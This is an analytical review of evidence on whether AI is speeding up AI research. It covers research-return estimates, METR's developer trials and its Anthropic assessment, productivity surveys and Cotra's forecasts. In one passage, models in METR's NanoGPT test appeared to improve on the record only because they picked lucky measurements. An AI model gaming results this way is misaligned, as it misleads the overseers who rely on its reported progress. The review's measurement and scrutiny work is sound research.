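The writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical than Forethought. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that AI's feedback on its own development would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put it at 10 to 20 per cent of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9 per cent per ECI point where 15 per cent is needed, which would put the feedback at 60 per cent of the threshold. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

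Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's case in four points. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each increase in its ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. There is no sign yet of acceleration. The last point, made in September 2026, is now out of date, because the November figures for time horizons and pretraining loss both show acceleration, though they do not show that AI caused it.

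The points about progress requiring ever more research have a different problem, which is their choice of axes. Suppose each ten-point rise in the ECI takes four times as much research as the previous one. A graph of the index against research effort then flattens sharply. But if a ten-point rise also makes AI four times as productive at research, the next ten points take no longer than the last, and if it makes AI five times as productive, they arrive sooner. If each point raises productivity by 9 per cent, ten points multiply it by only 2.4, and progress slows. The graph is the same in all three cases. Judging whether acceleration would sustain itself requires plotting the amount of research that AI can do instead of the index.

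Smith also describes a related argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and they conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, because every estimate above one in this section already allows for ideas getting harder to find. In image recognition, for example, each doubling of efficiency took about 1.6 times as much work as the one before, and the return was still 1.4.

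In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that very large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would produce dramatic gains. This amounts to a low λ in the Jones equation. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.6 and β stayed the same, the research return would halve.

### When AI replaces the people in the data

People did nearly all the research these estimates cover, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to it before 2025. The data therefore contain evidence about how quickly problems became harder, which should be much the same whoever works on them. There is almost no evidence about the other half of the self-improvement loop, the extent to which better AI increases research, because until recently there was no such effect to observe.

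The historical returns may be too low for AI, because AI researchers can become faster as well as more numerous. Companies could hire more people but could not make them think faster, so the data reflect only the effect of larger numbers, including the duplicated work that comes with them. In Forethought's model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, whereas making the same researchers 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times as fast. If all the improvements in software went into speed, Forethought's return of 1.2 would become 2, because speed involves no duplication. Experiments would still take time to run, however quickly the researchers thought.

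The size of the change suggests the opposite. If the return in image recognition was 1.4 and efficiency doubled every nine months, the number of researchers grew several hundredfold between 2012 and 2022. Forethought's scenario adds 900 times the present research labour all at once. An estimate based on a decade of gradual growth cannot refute Trammell's objection that much of the added work would have to wait for other work.

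The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects a sharper departure from past trends. He argues that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems within a few years, and that AI research is like mathematics because researchers can check the results and let AI practise on thousands of examples. If he is right, the past productivity of human researchers is a poor guide to how much research AI will do. But a jump in ability would not change how fast the remaining problems get harder.

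## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up AI research

Several groups have tried to estimate how much more research gets done with better AI, either by comparing work with and without AI or by asking the people who do the work. Researchers call the factor by which AI raises speed or output *uplift*, but they use the word for three quantities: how much faster someone finishes a task, how much more a researcher produces overall, and how much faster AI models improve.

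Even a very large speedup on one task may speed up AI progress only a little. Suppose debugging takes a third of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The researcher's work then takes 70 per cent as long, so they produce 1.43 times as much. But if computing power for experiments stays fixed and labour has a weight of one third, as in the calculation from OpenAI's spending, AI progress speeds up by only 13 per cent.

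METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) measures only task speed. An AI judge read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions from January 2026 and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. For the seven METR staff in the study, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures are best read as upper limits on the productivity gain, because they leave out work the staff did without AI and may include tasks that nobody would have done without it.

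### Trials with software developers

METR's 2025 randomised trial gives firmer evidence (summarised in *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, 2026). In it, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

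METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

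METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

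A few such omissions can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each, on which AI saves 10 per cent of the time, and one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2. AI makes the whole list 2.1 times as fast. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.1 times.

METR is considering other designs. It could assign everyone the same tasks, so that developers can't choose their own. It could also have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but that would make people even more reluctant to join. Some developers also run several AI agents at once and work on something else while they wait, so the time spent on one task has become hard to record.

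### People and agents on the same problem

Developers in these trials maintained ordinary software. The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to AI research. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. One method they invented, the Muon optimizer, has since spread widely.

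METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) uses the contest to compare people with AI agents working alone. Agents tend to find some improvements cheaply and then stall, while people keep finding more. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8 per cent. Combining this with an AI judge's estimates for other records, METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

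METR then gave six models the record from March 2026 and let each spend about $10,000 on computing over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on it, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the results, because the models had selected lucky measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. METR estimated that people would have achieved about 4 per cent for the same money. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

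The horizon in dollars depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, as METR shows by varying it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The evidence that the improvements are small is stronger than the evidence for any of these horizons. METR concluded in July 2026 that agents working alone had barely affected progress on NanoGPT. Companies have since released stronger models, and the comparison excludes people working with agents, which is how most AI research now happens.

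Benchmarks can make AI's contribution look much larger. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model sped up a program for training a language model by a factor of 52 on average, on a test where a fourfold speedup corresponds to four to eight hours of human work. METR warns that agents can do well on such textbook problems without being able to improve code that experts have spent years optimising.

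The contest also provides evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. While contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same. In the Jones equation, this puts β close to zero, which would make the research return enormous. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The early records cost only about $200 per 1 per cent, so the cost rose roughly twelvefold over the whole contest. METR attributes the rise to early contributors mostly copying known techniques, whose inventors had already done the work. The period of steady labour covers only one doubling of speed, and its cost figures are partly guesses by an AI judge, so it is weak evidence against the lower returns in the previous section.

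### What staff report

Surveys are the main source of figures from inside AI companies. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes a survey of 16 Anthropic staff that the company published in February 2026. The staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent. The median was 100 per cent, or a twofold uplift, and the mean was 152 per cent. If only one person answered 700 per cent, the mean without that answer would be about 115 per cent. Two months later, Anthropic reported a geometric mean uplift of about fourfold for Mythos Preview.

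The meaning of "four times as productive" is unclear. In one reading, offered by Redwood Research, Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. But an employee thinking only of coding tasks could honestly give the same answer while gaining far less overall.

In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers at various organisations how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial (METR,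 2026).

The most detailed criticism of Anthropic's survey is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). It focuses on a question about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50 per cent, so even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, the probability could have been anywhere from zero to 50 per cent.

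Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misread the question or changed their minds, though one never directly answered it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Staff could also read in the survey's title and introduction that the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 per cent. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

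The problems with the answer options do not affect the twofold median, but it comes from a small sample, and METR doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. Developers in 2025 misjudged that effect by 40 percentage points. An error of that size would not turn a fourfold uplift into a slowdown, but it makes small differences between surveys uninformative.

### What eight times as much code implies

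Anthropic has also published a figure that does not rely on impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works out how much more research this could represent. The simplest formula is

U = Mˢ

Here U is the uplift in a researcher's total output, M is the factor by which code output increases, and *s* is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If *s* is one half and AI helps only with coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

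This formula assumes that code and other work combine as a product. Kwa tests other ways of combining them with the same two-input formula that economists use for labour and computing power.

| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
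| Well (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster, so only a huge speed-up could produce eight times as much. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time on it and a smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is almost the same in both cases because the larger speed-up applies to code that adds less value. Kwa shows that, near the middle row, the effect of substitutability is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the multiple by which code output grows. This effect is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. Since 8 is close to that value, the uplift estimate changes little with substitutability.

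The uplift estimate is much more sensitive to the share of coding time. Kwa uses one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and says a fuller analysis should vary it. Under the simple formula, a share of one third gives an uplift of 2, and a share of 70 per cent gives 4.3.

Each line of code may also be worth less than before. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, though this figure is very uncertain. Correcting for both effects gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold than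 eightfold, which would give an uplift of about 1.6. But if AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It is more convincing than a survey of 16 people because it starts from a recorded quantity, but it still assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that gets the most research done.

### From researchers to models

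In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic estimates that AI had sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. The company thinks a fourfold uplift makes its models improve less than four times as fast because researchers need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Doubling the pace of progress through uplift would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

If a 40-fold uplift doubles the pace of progress, then the pace scales with uplift raised to the power log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. With that exponent, a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only 30 per cent. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent. Combined with the twofold median uplift from the same month, his estimate implies a similar exponent, between 0.20 and 0.26.

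Kwa instead uses an exponent of 0.55, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With that exponent, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 doubles its speed. A fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast with Anthropic's implied exponent but 2.1 times as fast with Greenblatt's. The disagreement over computing power therefore matters about as much as the disagreement over uplift, and no published experiment has settled it.

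### Experiments that could measure the feedback

Whether AI progress accelerates by itself depends on how much uplift rises as models improve, so even a perfect measurement of today's uplift would not be enough to determine it.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore want a randomised trial that measures the gain from extra capability. A company could give some teams its latest model and others an older one, then compare their progress. The two models would have to differ widely in capability. If they were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent gain, while METR's interval for new developers was 24 percentage points wide. If they were five points apart, the corresponding gains would be about 50 per cent and 100 per cent.

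An experiment that varied both the number of researchers and the amount of computing power would show how far one can replace the other. If doubling the staff made progress 1.2 times as fast, doubling the computing power made it 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both made it twice as fast, the joint speedup would exceed 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Doubling one input would then increase the speedup from doubling the other, and a shortage of computing power would hold back automated researchers. A joint speedup of exactly 1.8 would mean that the separate speedups multiply, and a smaller one would mean that the inputs can readily replace each other.

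Such an experiment diverts people and chips from other projects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents. Companies could use even fewer resources by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would have the usual weaknesses of surveys, but managers make similar judgements whenever they set budgets.

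Researchers could test the same software improvements on small and large models to find out whether better software reduces the need for computing power. If a method that halves the computation for a small model also halves it for a large one, laboratories can do more of their research with small experiments. Testing this at the largest scale would require a company's own computing power. None of these short experiments would show how quickly ideas get harder to find. Measuring that requires a record of effort and progress on leading models over years, similar to the one for NanoGPT.

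### From a fourfold uplift to 9 per cent

Until someone runs these experiments, the best available test is the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds one:

research return × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The estimate of the research return assumes that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments all triple each year. Efficiency then grows as fast as research effort, so the return is 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before.

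To estimate the effect of better algorithms, they compare models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. Multiplying that computing power by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. They assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same factor has the same effect, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

These two values determine the threshold. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. At that rate, productivity doubles over 4.5 points, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

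To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the uplift was roughly zero in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research only 1.5-fold, less than the doubling needed to sustain the pace, so progress slows.

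Multiplying the three quantities gives 0.56. The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Strength of the feedback, with the threshold at 1 |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| Uplift is twofold instead of fourfold | 0.28 |
| Uplift affects only labour, which is a third of research effort | 0.19 |

The growth of algorithmic efficiency can therefore reverse the result. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, and one estimate that includes the later stages of training is tenfold. But the fourfold uplift describes people's work, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that total research output rises by less. The table's bottom row corrects for this, and the feedback is then only 0.39 even with tenfold growth in efficiency. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it comes from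 a survey about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. The feedback was therefore probably below the threshold over this period, but nobody can say with confidence how far below.

The same paper gives a way to estimate the gain per point without surveys. According to older studies, one more ECI point has the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The gain in research per point is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Even at the top of that range, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers to gain 15 per cent per point. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

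The speedup from AI may be rising very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This is one reason to expect each new point of AI intelligence to add more research than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two models that were of almost no use to researchers.

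The 9 per cent figure is an average over 16 points, so it is consistent with such a rise. If uplift went from one to two over the first 12 points and from two to four over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent to researchers' output. Anthropic's surveys fit this pattern, with a median of two for Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean of four for Mythos Preview, but these are different kinds of average and may come from different groups of staff. If labour is a third of research effort, 19 per cent more output from researchers means about 6 per cent more research, still well short of 15 per cent.

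## What has been observed inside AI laboratories

The estimate of 9 per cent per ECI point depends on what staff say about their own productivity. Records of how fast a company's models improve would be a more direct test, but AI companies keep most of them private. In 2026, Anthropic let METR study its records and interview its researchers. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

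### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

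*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates, some of the most useful data, let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, which avoids the distortion that changing release delays cause in public trends. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it worked from Anthropic's records of their performance.

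Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

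METR took no payment, but it accepted free tokens and used most of them to analyse the data. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### About twice as fast

METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Most of the team judged that progress on these tasks was about twice as fast in October 2026 as it was on average from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

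The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The table compares this result with other analyses of the same period. Two of them come from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum thread in which dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
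|---|---|
| METR's main fit to AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| One-off jump with Claude Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The interval in the top row understates the overall uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR's alternative assumptions about difficulty mostly fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the scores alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10 per cent.

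One of METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that Anthropic's index understated the company's earlier progress. The index now rises about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of the graph. If the earlier pace was really 21 points a year rather than 15, the ratio of the current pace to the earlier one is 1.4 rather than 1.9. If this explanation is right, 1.4 is closer to the truth.

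The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If competitors' models score well partly because of training aimed at the tests, including those models makes hard benchmarks look easier than they are. In that case, Anthropic's newest models get too little credit for solving those benchmarks, and 1.4 is too low. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right.

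It is also unclear how much of the change was a one-time jump and how much was a lasting speed-up. The results for released models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. METR's data make that less plausible, because newer, unreleased models continue the steeper rise. But dprkay's fits show that a jump combined with a steeper slope also matches the data well, and the lasting speed-up is then smaller than in METR's main estimate. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate any later change.

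### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR attributed the speed-up to AI partly because it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for a majority of it, perhaps about 80 per cent. This estimate is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic redacted the main reasons for it.

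The publicly available interviews give mixed evidence about AI's contribution. One researcher reported trying far more experiments, having previously skipped some because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay counts two researchers who mentioned hiring among the eleven whom METR quotes. A third researcher preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. The company's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

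In November 2026, the writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's recent speed-up had a different cause. Anthropic may simply have made the same change to its training that OpenAI made a year earlier. The ECI's pace nearly doubled when reasoning models arrived in 2024, mainly because of a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

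METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule out the late arrival of reasoning training as an explanation for the speed-up. A company can move computing power into reinforcement learning, or use it better there, while its total grows at the usual rate. METR saw data on training compute in each area, so it may have had good reason to reject the explanation, but outsiders can't check. OpenAI's faster pace continued after 2024, so the fact that Anthropic's also continued doesn't prove that AI is sustaining it. The late arrival of reasoning training is still a serious rival explanation for the start of the speed-up, and METR's own account of that period is compatible with it. The two accounts conflict over what kept progress fast a year later.

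If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and other factors contribute the remaining 1.15. Applying the same share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

### What the companies measure themselves

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from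 one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered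 it plausible that they had crossed its early warning threshold.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls the change over a year a paradigm shift.

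The share of the work that AI does is different from the speed-up it provides, though. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work without taking any staff time and gave no help with the rest, the same people could get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. Larger gains have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Anthropic has tested how well models choose what to try next in research. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive turn. It showed models the session up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026, each with a standard error of about four percentage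 points. Anthropic notes that it picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the test tracks progress between models but does not show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. This agrees with METR's finding in October that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs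 of life".

According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

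Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, later gave AI more credit. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a lot to each new model while the pace stays the same if the remaining problems get harder at a matching rate. The interview included no measurement to replace the one from October, so Google DeepMind's published evidence still shows steady progress.

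### Why a doubled speed is not a return above one

Anthropic's policy threshold and METR's estimate both concern speed. The research return describes how that speed changes as AI improves, with staff and computing power held fixed. A company's research return can be above or below one at any speed.

Two hypothetical companies used to double the efficiency of their software every six months and now, because of AI, do it every three. In this example, AI does all their research from now on, and neither company adds chips or staff. In the Jones equation, β is 0.5 for both, while λ is 0.4 for the first company and 0.6 for the second, which gives research returns of 0.8 and 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes 7 per cent longer than the last at the first company and 7 per cent less time at the second. The next four doublings take 13.4 months at the first and 10.8 months at the second. After a year,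 the difference between them would be too small to detect with an estimate as uncertain as METR's.

Real companies are harder to judge because they keep adding resources. Training compute at Anthropic kept growing during the year that METR studied, and dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Even a speed-up driven by AI could depend on this growth in compute and staff.

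The assessment still contains some evidence about feedback. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which AI with a higher ECI score provides more research labour, which increases total research effort and raises the score again. Davidson treats the report as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to think that progress will accelerate once it arrives. Cotra adds that a sustained speed-up is more informative than a brief one, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

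In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each ECI point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort to reach the threshold. As a rough comparison, if Anthropic's index rose 29 points in a year, research effort would have had to grow nearly sixtyfold to meet that condition. The table shows the gain per point that several estimates of AI's effect would imply.

| Estimate of AI's effect by October 2026 | Factor | Gain per point over 29 points |
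|---|---|---|
| Speed of model progress, AI's part only | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| Cotra's estimate of labour uplift, with labour as half of research effort | 3.2 | 4% |
| Cotra's estimate, with labour as the only input | 10 | 8.3% |
| Informal staff polls, with labour as the only input | 12 | 8.9% |

The top row is not a fair test, because the condition applies to research effort rather than to the speed of progress, and part of any extra effort goes into overcoming harder problems. The middle two rows correct for that. The whole comparison rests on these assumptions:

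- A point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as a point on the public ECI.
- The index rose by the 29 points that dprkay's trend line gives for a year.
- AI provided no uplift in October 2025.
- All of the later uplift came from better models, and none from better tools, larger budgets for running them or more practice.
- The research return and the effect of better algorithms on the index are the same as in the original calibration.

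The assumptions about uplift make the results too high, since Anthropic had already been using coding agents for eight months by October 2025. The assumption about the research return could make the threshold too high. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, the required gain falls to between 7 and 8 per cent per point. The two bottom rows would then meet the threshold, but they leave out the computing power that experiments need. The more realistic figure of 4 per cent would still fall short.

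An average over a year could also obscure a recent increase. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold uplift in March 2026 and a twelvefold one in October. At 29 points a year, the index would have risen about 17 points in those seven months, so uplift grew by about 6.7 per cent per point, which is no faster than the year's average. However, the October figure comes from emoji votes on Slack, and the two polls asked different questions. METR's findings are therefore consistent with strong feedback that is still below the threshold, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated earlier.

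### Forecasts from the same estimate

Cotra expects the feedback to have a much larger effect. She starts by working out how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress.

Cotra measures overall progress as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If each normally supplies half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the rate of overall progress. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

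Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra gives labour and computing power equal weight, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten, because several months of faster progress have used up many of the easier ideas. A tenfold uplift here means each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

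Cotra notes that the result is close to the twelvefold uplift that staff reported in polls. The agreement is encouraging, but METR regarded those polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra considers values well above or below ten plausible.

She extrapolates that this help will compound. Better models speed up researchers further, so the next models arrive sooner and help even more. If that continues, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She calls it naive because it assumes that further uplift will keep producing faster progress at a similar rate.

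The amount of uplift needed to double the pace of algorithmic progress again is therefore crucial. With equal weights for labour and computing power, it takes four times as much uplift, before allowing for harder problems. Anthropic's figures suggest that it takes more. If a twelvefold uplift made overall progress only 1.7 times as fast, the pace rose with uplift to the power 0.21, close to the exponent implied by Anthropic's earlier statements. Doubling the pace again would take about 26 times as much uplift. Part of the difference arises because the easy ideas have already been used up, but forecasts have to allow for that too. On these numbers, compounding within a year is possible, but uplift would have to grow much faster than it did in 2026.

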